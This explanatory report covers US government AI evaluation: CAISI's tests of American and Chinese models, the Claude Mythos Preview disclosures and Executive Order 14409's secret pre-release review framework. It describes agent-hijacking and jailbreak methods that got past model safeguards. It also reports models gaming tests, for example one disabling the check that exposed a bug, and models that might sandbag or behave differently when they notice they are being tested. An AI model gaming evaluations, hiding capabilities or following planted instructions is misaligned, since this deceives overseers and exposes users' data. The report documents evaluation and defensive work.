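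Safeguards must also protect users from other people. NIST defines agent hijacking as planting malicious instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email or a website. The agent may then send the user's private data to the attacker or run harmful code. In early experiments with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, NIST used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces and services from researchers at ETH Zurich. The simulations include a bank and a travel agency.

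CAISI has since built its own private test, with simulated emails, calendars and documents. It selected the best of 31 public attacks for each model, and none of them hijacked GLM-5.2. It then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. The tailored attacks eventually hijacked GLM-5.2, which resisted for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American ones.

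### Reporting back to American developers

With Chinese models, CAISI's main product is usually a public report. With American models it is usually private advice to the developer.

In the earliest public examples, the US and UK institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in 2024, before their release. The institutes tested each model's abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and compared them with those of earlier models. They also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards and found that publicly available jailbreaks could bypass them. Both reports described the findings as preliminary because the testers had limited time and resources.

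The work in 2025 was more like a joint search for weaknesses than an exam. For example, CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent. According to OpenAI, the testers at first thought the flaws were useless because other protections blocked them. They then combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, and the combined attack worked about half the time. A team that knew only conventional software security, or only AI, might well have missed it.

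Anthropic gave CAISI and the UK institute early versions of the filters it uses to stop Claude from helping with dangerous tasks. The testers found several ways past them, including a general method that worked across many requests. Anthropic redesigned part of the system instead of only blocking that method. It also said that the testers found subtler weaknesses when they had detailed information about the safeguards and could test them repeatedly.

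These cases are better evidence than any benchmark score that testing can reduce risk, because testers found a specific weakness and the company fixed it. But the accounts come mainly from the companies and don't show how many similar weaknesses remained.

### What CAISI has found in Chinese models

The AI Action Plan told CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models, and it has published at least six such evaluations since September 2025.

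| Published | Model | Tests | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 19 benchmarks, with four US models for comparison | Behind US models, especially in software and cyber tasks |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Eight ability benchmarks and a censorship test | The best Chinese model at its release, but a modest improvement |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About eight months behind the frontier |
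| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Nine ability benchmarks, plus hijacking and safeguards | Similar overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | ExploitBench and a simulated network, with UK AISI | Above GLM-5.2, well below the best US models |
| September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber ability | The most cyber-capable open-weight model |

The first evaluation, of DeepSeek's models, was also the most political. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The security results support his claim best. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow a hijacker's instructions.

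The best American model solved over 20% more cyber and software tasks than the best DeepSeek model, but the models were closer in other fields. According to scores that CAISI published with its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V3.1 got 89.0% on a test of general knowledge, against 89.8% for GPT-5, and beat Anthropic's Opus 4 on both mathematics tests.

Kimi K2 Thinking matched DeepSeek V3.1 on one cyber benchmark, with 40% each, and beat it on another by 50.5% to 36.7%. CAISI also found that the model agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points about 26% of the time when asked in Chinese and 7% in English. These agreement rates may matter to a government choosing which models to buy, but they have little to do with the risks of weapons and cyberattacks.

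In 2025 CAISI found that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. By 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. Its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more, depending on the task.

Kimi K3 showed the clearest sign of practical hacking ability in an open-weight model up to that point. In the 32-step simulated network attack, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, however, it never reached the most serious level, running code of its choice on the target. The best models reached that level for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

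One success in ten attempts is weak evidence about how often Kimi K3 would succeed. By a standard calculation, the true rate could be anywhere from less than 1% to about 45%. But a single success shows that the model can do it, and an attacker can keep trying. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended business networks without help once someone had given it initial access and told it to attack.

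The gap may also be narrower in cyber than overall. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was similar in cyber ability to an American model about four months older, but similar overall to one about six months older.

GLM-5.3 followed in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) quotes CAISI's conclusion that the model was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In the researchers' own simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and benefits from the comparison, but their result is consistent with CAISI's findings on GLM-5.2.

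### Why a result can mislead

Testers often have little time. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, so an assessment was most useful before then. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment on 23 July. They ran only selected cyber tests because of how the model was hosted, and they based its overall cyber rating on ExploitBench alone. They called the results preliminary and gave the rating a wider margin of error than other models' ratings. A developer's launch date can create similar time pressure in pre-release testing, and a weakness that takes weeks to find may emerge only after the public has the model.

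Models sometimes cheat on tests. CAISI built a tool to search the records of its own agent tests and found two kinds of cheating. In some cases a model looked up the answer, for instance by finding a published solution to a hacking puzzle online. In others it satisfied the automatic scorer without doing the task. For example, one model that had to fix a bug disabled the check that was exposing it.

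Successful cheating was rare on most benchmarks. On a set of 40 hacking puzzles, CAISI found three cases for GPT-5 and one for o3, another OpenAI model. On 498 software tasks, it found five cases of o4-mini writing code to suit the tests. Cheating was a bigger problem on a set of 15 tasks about known software flaws, where several models found ways to produce the required effect without exploiting the intended flaw. A few loopholes can distort the score on such a small benchmark. CAISI's staff checked the successful cases by hand but acknowledged that the tool could have missed others.

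Cheating usually makes a model look more capable at the intended task than it is. It can also reveal a danger, since a model that ignores the rules of a test may ignore a user's instructions elsewhere. The problem has continued with newer models. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the private testing company Irregular found GLM-5.3 breaking instructions during evaluations.

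A model may notice that it is being tested and behave differently. It might refuse more often than it would with a real user, making its safeguards look stronger, or deliberately do badly, hiding a dangerous ability. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the model sometimes remarked that it was probably being tested. CAISI's assessments of GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 do not describe any check for this. Simulated networks and made-up emails are often easy to spot, and making them more realistic takes time and money.

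The hardest step is estimating how much damage a model is likely to cause from what it can do. The simulated network that Kimi K3 attacked had no defenders, no security software and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had made sure that it could be breached. A company with a good security team would be a much harder target. But criminals can attack thousands of companies and need only a few to be careless.

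Benchmarks also don't measure how much a model helps the person using it. A model that solves hacking puzzles may help a beginner a great deal but add little for an expert who could already solve them. Evaluators call this help uplift, and they can measure it directly by comparing how people do on the same task with and without the model. Such studies are slow and expensive, and in biology they need careful limits so that they don't teach anyone to make a weapon.

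Nearly all of CAISI's published comparisons are between models, which is enough to rank them but not to estimate how many more attacks will succeed. The centre is now working on this problem, and NIST has issued a draft guide to evaluating uplift, which is open for public comment until 22 February 2027.

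## How did Claude Mythos Preview lead to an executive order?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. In between, officials considered mandatory vetting of new models but dropped the idea, and Trump called off a signing ceremony hours before it was due to start. Fear of what the model could do was probably the main reason for the order, though other pressures contributed. Much of this account comes from unnamed officials and industry figures, some of whom had reasons to blame one another.

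### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes thousands of previously unknown software flaws that the company had found with Mythos Preview over a few weeks. Many were critical, and they included flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The model had found nearly all of them without human guidance, and had written attacks that exploited many of them. Anthropic gave three examples, all of which the software's maintainers had already fixed:

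- a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it;
- a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem;
- several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, that together let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine.

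Outsiders could check these examples because all three programs are open source. Anthropic was the only source for the total of thousands, and it had a commercial interest in making its model look powerful. For many of the unfixed flaws, the company published a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that would let it prove later that it had known the details.

Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. The company first needed safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try them on a less capable model. It expected other developers, including careless ones, to match the model's capabilities before long, so it wanted defenders to have a head start. It gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

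### How officials reacted

On the day of the announcement, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of large banks at the Treasury to warn them about Mythos and similar models. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reported the meeting based on unnamed sources, and Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, later confirmed it on Fox News. Officials probably already knew about the model, since Anthropic said it had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with them.

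Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 17 April, while the company was still fighting the Defense Department over its contract. Anthropic and the White House both called the meeting productive. When reporters asked Trump about it, he replied "I have no idea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reported that the administration was also seeking wider government access to the model.

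According to press reports cited by Kahn (2026) in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, the White House soon stopped Anthropic, on national security grounds, from giving more companies access to Mythos. Kahn called this an ad hoc licensing process for one model, and noted that OpenAI's programme for sharing GPT-5.5 had not faced the same scrutiny. On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it had given another 150 organisations access.

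### From compulsory vetting to voluntary review

In late April, White House officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on plans for more oversight. The New York Times reported the plans on 4 May, citing unnamed officials and people briefed on the talks. Bloomberg's *White House Weighs AI Working Group, Model Testing, NYT Reports* (2026) said they included an executive order creating a working group on AI, and possibly a government review process for new models. Some officials wanted the government to have first access to models but not the power to block them. A White House official dismissed talk of an order as "speculation".

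Two days later, Hassett confirmed on the record that the White House was studying an executive order. Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) quoted him as wanting developers to release risky models only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a drug off the market, so the comparison implied that developers would need a licence to release these models. Wiles posted the same day that the administration was not "in the business of picking winners and losers", which Kahn describes as a rebuke to Hassett.

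Unnamed sources told the conservative news site the Daily Signal that officials had considered at least two compulsory versions of the review. *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that one draft would have required companies to give the government early access. Some officials preferred to make review a condition of government contracts, which would have been easier to defend in court because the government has wide freedom to set terms for what it buys. By 20 May only voluntary vetting remained, and the draft did not specify what would happen if officials found a model dangerous.

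Agencies were also competing for control of model testing. According to the Washington Post, as summarised by Kahn, the Commerce Department wanted to keep its lead while intelligence agencies sought the job. The draft gave the NSA the final say on which models qualified for review. One person told Politico that industry officials had asked for the intelligence agencies to lead. The Treasury's role puzzled some companies more, and a tech industry source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) questioned what expertise the department had in finding software flaws.

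The companies wanted different things. OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, publicly supported working with the government on safe deployment, and Kahn reports that Anthropic also favoured the voluntary system. But three unnamed people told Politico that industry officials had pushed to cut the early-access period from 90 days to 14. A long period would be a burden for developers that release new models every few months. Some in industry also worried that it would stop them from sharing a model with allied governments that wanted to run their own tests.

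### The cancelled signing

The White House invited technology executives to a signing ceremony on Thursday 21 May, giving them about a day's notice. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House cancelled the ceremony roughly three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters about the order, "I didn't like certain aspects of it." He did not name them, but said he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China and that the order "could have been a blocker".

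Most accounts give the central role to David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as Trump's AI and crypto czar in March but still advised the president. Science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross were among those who briefed Sacks on the draft, and officials thought he could accept it. He began to object on Wednesday night. A senior White House official said that Sacks called Trump on Thursday morning without telling White House staff and "derailed it" (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026, *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*).

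According to the same unnamed sources, Sacks told Trump that companies were already cooperating and that federal review would slow them down in the race with China. He also feared that a voluntary review might later become compulsory. Sacks did not respond to Politico, and the official who blamed him may have wanted to protect the staff who had prepared the failed event. But the account fits his public statements. On his podcast that month, he argued that pre-release approvals were "solving a problem that didn't really exist", because companies were already keeping models like Mythos from the public. That was true of Anthropic, but future developers might not all be as cautious.

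The roles of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, are less certain. The Washington Post reported that they had helped persuade Trump not to sign, and Axios also reported that they spoke to him before the cancellation. *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026) reports that Musk and Meta both disputed this timing. Musk said he spoke to Trump only after the cancellation and still did not know what was in the order, and Meta said Zuckerberg's call also came later. Both men ran companies developing advanced models, so they had an interest in the outcome.

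There were also simpler explanations for the delay. One unnamed source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation". Four people told Politico that it was partly because several chief executives could not attend at short notice. These explanations are compatible with a call from Sacks, which would have had more effect if Trump already disliked the order.

### What changed before Trump signed

Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross revived the order within days, according to unnamed sources in WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Executives at several of the largest AI companies helped by telling the administration it could not postpone a framework forever while their models kept improving. Officials worked through the weekend and met on Monday 1 June, with Sacks joining by phone. Trump decided that industry would accept a 30-day period and approved the order that night.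 Aides finished the text on Tuesday morning, and he signed it that day without a ceremony.

Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the full unsigned draft, which readers can compare with the final text in the Federal Register. Most of the move away from mandatory vetting had happened before 21 May.

| | Ideas considered earlier | Unsigned May draft | Signed order |
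|---|---|---|---|
| Company participation | Compulsory, or a condition of government contracts | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Government access before other trusted partners | Length not reported | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Licensing | Hassett suggested proof of safety before release | Ruled out | Ruled out in the same words |
| Commerce Department's role | Disputed with intelligence agencies | Agencies consult the director of NIST | Agencies consult the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST |

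The other differences are minor wording changes. Some news reports exaggerated the revision. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) presented the ban on licensing as a feature of the new version, and The Washington Times (2026) described a clause on hiring cybersecurity specialists as new. Both provisions were already in the May draft.

The ban on licensing mattered to the order's opponents. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports, citing one unnamed source, that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, had pushed for the ban. If so, they had secured it before Sacks helped stop the signing. The same source credited Sacks with shortening the access period.

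Sacks publicly called the cut to 30 days a "game changer" because developers could now take part without delaying their releases. However, both versions set only a maximum number of days. The shorter period mainly reduced the pressure on a company that wanted to cooperate but feared falling behind a competitor that didn't cooperate.

In a post quoted in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), Sacks also said that participants in the talks had agreed to cover only models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities (eg Mythos)". He did not expect the order to cover routine updates. The signed text contains no such limit and lets the director of the NSA set the threshold. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute saw the order as otherwise a step in the right direction, but warned that this discretion could let the government target companies it was fighting with, such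 as Anthropic.

### Did Mythos cause the order?

The order does not mention Mythos or Anthropic, so the case for a connection depends on other evidence. The administration had spent a year removing AI rules but was planning new oversight within a month of Anthropic's announcement, which suggests a link. Sacks's post is stronger evidence because he took part in the negotiations and, despite distrusting government review, gave Mythos as his example of what the order was for.

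The order's contents also suggest that Mythos influenced it. Unlike Biden's order, Trump's calls for a review of cyber capabilities only. It lets selected partners use a powerful model early to strengthen their defences, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos. It also gives a leading role to the Treasury, whose secretary had spent April warning banks about Mythos.

Other models also worried officials. Kahn reports that tests by OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-5.5 almost as capable as Mythos. Sacks expected Chinese models to have advanced cyber capabilities within six months. If Anthropic had never built Mythos, officials would probably have faced the same problem a few weeks or months later. Mythos best explains why they acted in spring 2026 and why they concentrated on software flaws.

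Officials may have had other reasons to act. Mitchell's unnamed sources mentioned fear of AI-enabled attacks before the November midterm elections. One person told WIRED that Bessent also wanted to explore a similar framework with China, but that those talks had to wait until the administration settled its domestic policy.

Public opinion was moving in favour of regulation too, including among Republicans. Shortly before the planned signing, Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other supporters of the president urged him to have powerful models tested and approved before release. A poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, found that 79% of Republican voters favoured government testing before release and 87% favoured letting the government block models that threatened national security. This pressure probably made it harder for Trump to abandon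 the order, but it explains little about the order's contents. The order gave the government no power to block a model, and it did not address voters' worries about jobs, children or electricity bills.

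## How does model review work under Executive Order 14409?

Under Executive Order 14409, developers can let the government examine their most capable models for cyber risks before release. If the director of the NSA decides that a model passes a classified threshold, it becomes a covered frontier model. The developer may then give officials access for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it. These partners are organisations that get the model before its general release, mainly to strengthen their own defences. The developer can refuse at every stage. Officials have reviewed models from at least three companies, but the White House has kept the detailed rules secret.

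### What section 3 sets out

Section 3 of the order gave officials 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to build a test and design a voluntary framework around it. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the work and must consult the Commerce Department, the president's science adviser and the White House chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director).

The test is a "classified benchmarking process" for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The agencies must also set the threshold at which a model counts as covered. The Federal Register text includes no sample tasks or passing score. Because the test concerns only cyber capabilities, a model that excelled at designing biological viruses but was poor at hacking would not be covered. Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer may never learn how close its model came to the threshold.

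The order is ambiguous about what the NSA director decides. Right after discussing the threshold, it assigns "such a determination" to the director, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and others from the Defense Department. This could mean that the director either sets the threshold or decides which models cross it. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, takes the narrower view that the agencies set the threshold together and the director applies it to individual models. On either reading, the officials consulted cannot overrule the director, and the order provides no appeal.

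The framework must let a developer do three things:

1. ask the government whether a model still under development is covered;
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", under rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property;
3. work with the government to select those partners.

Under the order, the 30 days end when the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as ending with public release. The public may not get the model until weeks later, so officials could have it for much longer than 30 days before its general release. The order doesn't specify how long partners get the model before the public does, or how to count the days if a developer skips the partner stage and releases a model to everyone at once.

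Section 3 ends with the ban on licensing that Sacks and others had wanted: "Nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize" a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new models. Officials therefore can't cite section 3 as the legal basis for requiring a licence. But the ban covers only that section, and section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. Section 5 also prevents anyone from using the order to enforce rights against the government in court, so a developer whose review ran to 40 days could not sue for breach of the order.

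### A hypothetical model

Suppose a company finishes training a closed model in December 2026. It plans to give the model to selected banks and utilities on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 April. The table is based on the text of the order.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | The company asks officials whether the model is covered | The company can skip this step, and the order gives officials no way to demand the model |
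| 25 January | The NSA director consults the other officials and designates the model | The company cannot veto the designation, but it creates no duty to hand over the model |
| 30 January | Government access begins, 30 days before the partner release | The company can refuse access or offer a shorter period, such as two weeks |
| 10 February | The company and officials discuss which partners should get the model | Either side can object to a name, and the order has no rule for settling a dispute |
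| 24 February | Testers find that the model can break into a common industrial control system, and officials ask for a month's delay | The company can say no, because the order gives officials no veto |
| 1 March | Partners receive the model and start looking for flaws in their own systems | The company can still cancel or postpone |
| 1 April | The public receives the model | Officials have no veto under the order |

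In this example, the government gets the model 61 days before the public. The partner stage may reduce the danger even if the company refuses to delay. If the makers of the control system are among the partners, they have a month to fix the flaw before anyone else can use the model to find it.

Officials who were still worried on 24 February would have to persuade the company or use a power outside the order. The Bureau of Industry and Security could require an export licence, as it did for two Anthropic models in June 2026. This possibility makes refusing riskier for the company than it looks in the table. A legal briefing published by Mondaq suggests that taking part may be close to compulsory in practice, because a company that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

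The Congressional Research Service warns that a voluntary scheme could also miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, officials define covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short to find the risks. Only the last of these would be a problem in the example above. The table would not include a developer that never contacted the government.

### The rest of the order and NSPM-11

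Most of the order's other provisions concern defending computer systems. Officials had until 2 July to prioritise the protection of military, intelligence and civilian government networks. CISA also had to make it easier for state and local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure to obtain security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The order gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples. Designating a model as covered can therefore help defenders as well as burden its developer, because it identifies a model that CISA may want defenders to use.

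The Treasury had the same deadline to work with AI companies and infrastructure operators to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. When several companies scan the same software with powerful models, they may find the same flaws repeatedly and overwhelm the people who have to fix them. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the scanning, check that the flaws are real and decide which fixes are most urgent. The administration announced it in mid-July as Gold Eagle, according to ISMS.online's *White House AI collaboration scheme should inspire broader AI supply chain introspection*.

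By September the plan had shrunk from the broad coordination system that officials described in July to a scheme based on VINCE, a platform for reporting vulnerabilities, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Commentators doubted that the Computer Emergency Response Team Coordination Center could handle the number of reports AI would produce, and worried that a single store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. Funding could also be a problem, because the Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse for fiscal year 2027.

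The order also directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, including those who use AI agents to take data unlawfully. It relies on existing laws against identity fraud, computer fraud and wire fraud.

Three days after the order, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which mainly concerns the government's own use of AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff. The systems they adopt must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The Defense and Energy departments and the director of national intelligence must join the NSA in helping industry with security, which could include joint testing and technical support.

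NSPM-11 gives the government another reason to want early access to models, though it does not change the review process. Officials who receive a covered model may be checking it for danger while colleagues elsewhere in government hope to use it.

### What the White House delivered

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. It was unclear from the announcement whether the classified benchmark, which had the same deadline, was ready. Faegre Drinker thought the benchmark appeared to have been delayed.

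Officials presented the framework to companies at the White House the next day. Attendees included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Companies had already commented on a draft. At the meeting they could read the final version but not scan or photograph it, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), so even participants have had to rely largely on memory.

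Public knowledge of the framework's contents comes from unnamed people briefed on the meeting. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework defines a covered model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. This definition seems narrower than the order's because it excludes open models, which the order does not. It also seems broader because "national security risks" could include help with weapons, while the order bases designation on cyber capabilities. The framework apparently does not define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". One source told Axios that the definition amounts to telling companies they will know a new frontier model when they are making one.

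Under other reported terms, companies would keep a submitted model in a high-security environment, log who used it and limit employees' access during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes this limit to apply to the developer's own employees. If so, it would reduce the risk of a company using a dangerous model internally before release, which pre-release testing can miss. It would also hinder developers' work, because they now use their newest models to write code and do research.

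Officials encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release. Testing them at that stage makes the results more relevant to the product customers will use, but leaves less time to fix problems. The timing also doesn't quite match the order's plan for developers to ask about models "under development".

### Why the framework leaves out open models

The framework excludes open models and disclaims any restriction on them after release. This is a large gap because review before release would be especially valuable for these models. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, whereas the developer of a closed model can add a filter or cut off a user when a problem emerges later.

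The exclusion makes more sense for Chinese developers, who were unlikely to volunteer their models anyway. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy calls the framework a "pre-release cooperation mechanism" that "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3. He treats limits on the use of Chinese models as a separate policy dispute. The government can still download and test those models after release, as CAISI has done.

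American companies that release open models avoid the cost of a review, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Nolan reports that some of these companies don't know whether they could submit an open model for review. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials told companies on 4 August that they were considering adding open models.

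### Which models have officials reviewed?

The government has not published a list of covered frontier models or participating companies. The best public account is *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026), which cites unnamed sources who said in October that officials had used the voluntary process for top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Company statements support parts of this. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the review of the company's Astra model a "productive process" (Axios, *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). OpenAI had rated Astra "critical" for cyber capabilities on its own scale, but that does not show that the NSA designated the model. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. The framework was not yet final, so Google may have done this under a different arrangement.

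Curi's sources said that the Commerce Department manages the reviews. This is surprising, because the order does not mention CAISI and Axios had reported in August that officials from several agencies would share the work. The arrangement is closer to what OpenAI wanted. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that OpenAI's lobbyist Chris Lehane had favoured CAISI for the evaluations and worried that the benchmarking process would leave companies unsure how much scrutiny to expect from the NSA. But the Commerce Department may not be fully in charge. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

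The government was helping to choose trusted partners before it finished the framework. In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed but said that such a process should not become "the long-term default" (O'Brien, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). OpenAI released the model on 9 July.

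Government records released in a lawsuit suggest that this continued. The Office of the National Cyber Director has acknowledged 28 messages to AI companies between 25 June and 17 September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) paraphrases the office as saying that the messages identified trusted partners "cleared for pre-release access to a covered model". This is the strongest public evidence that the government has treated at least one model as covered, though the description doesn't name the model or its developer.

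Officials began clearing partners at least five weeks before the framework, dated 31 July, set out written rules for doing so. The government said the names came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. So it seems that a developer proposes customers and the government decides which of them can have early access. That gives officials more control than the order's word "collaborate" implies.

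A White House official denied in July that the administration approves releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of a CNBC story. The denial may be accurate, since clearing a company's early customers is different from approving a model's public launch. But while only cleared customers can use a model, the difference matters little to everyone else.

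### Attempts to get the text

The White House told companies in August that it did not plan to publish the framework. It was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By then, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems and the demand for answers had grown. More than two dozen organisations signed a letter asking for the text. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) lists among the signatories both Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group, and Public Citizen, a consumer group often critical of business.

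The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies, and sued four agencies and White House offices on 1 September. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that officials are choosing, without oversight from Congress or the public, which customers get an important technology.

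The lawsuit led the White House science office to release 132 pages in September, with nearly everything redacted. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) could learn little from them except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, were involved in the discussions.

On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 further records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that it did so despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. The government did have to supply an index describing what it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's summary of that index contains most of what is known about the records:

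| Record | Date in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July | 7 pages |
| Draft executive order, including discussion of legal authority with Justice Department lawyers | 24 May | 7 pages |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners | 25 June to 17 September | 46 pages |

When Protect Democracy asked for records on the framework's legal authority, the government pointed to the draft order. The government may have no separate legal analysis of the finished framework, or its search may have missed one. A voluntary programme needs little legal authority, but officials would need more if they were in effect deciding who could buy a product.

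The government says that publishing the framework could cause "grave damage to national security". A court may find that hard to accept for the whole document. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out that the order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. Officials have also shown the text to company staff, though the government can share classified information with people who hold clearances without giving up its secrecy. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the dispute by early November.

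### How much needs to be secret?

The case for secrecy is strongest for the benchmark. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to fail them and avoid designation. The tasks might also reveal flaws that the government knows about but has not yet fixed, or show foreign hackers which methods American officials fear most. CAISI keeps some of its own test questions private for a similar reason, though it publishes the scores.

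There is also a reasonable case for withholding the names of trusted partners. Hackers could use the names to target banks and utilities that have early access to a powerful model, since stealing one employee's login might be easier than breaking into the developer. Publishing the names would also reveal a company's customers to its competitors.

The case for secrecy is much weaker for the rules, such as how to submit a model, which agency reviews it and what happens if the two sides disagree. Mitchell reports that defenders of the secrecy cited national security and said the framework was still evolving. But agencies often publish rules and revise them later. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours new technology, accepted that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works".

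Secrecy can also weaken the reviews. Industry sources told Semafor, in *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*, that companies absent from the August meeting may not volunteer their models because they know too little about the terms. Allied governments don't know whether they can be trusted partners. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, also asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments, which matters to testers such as the UK AI Security Institute.

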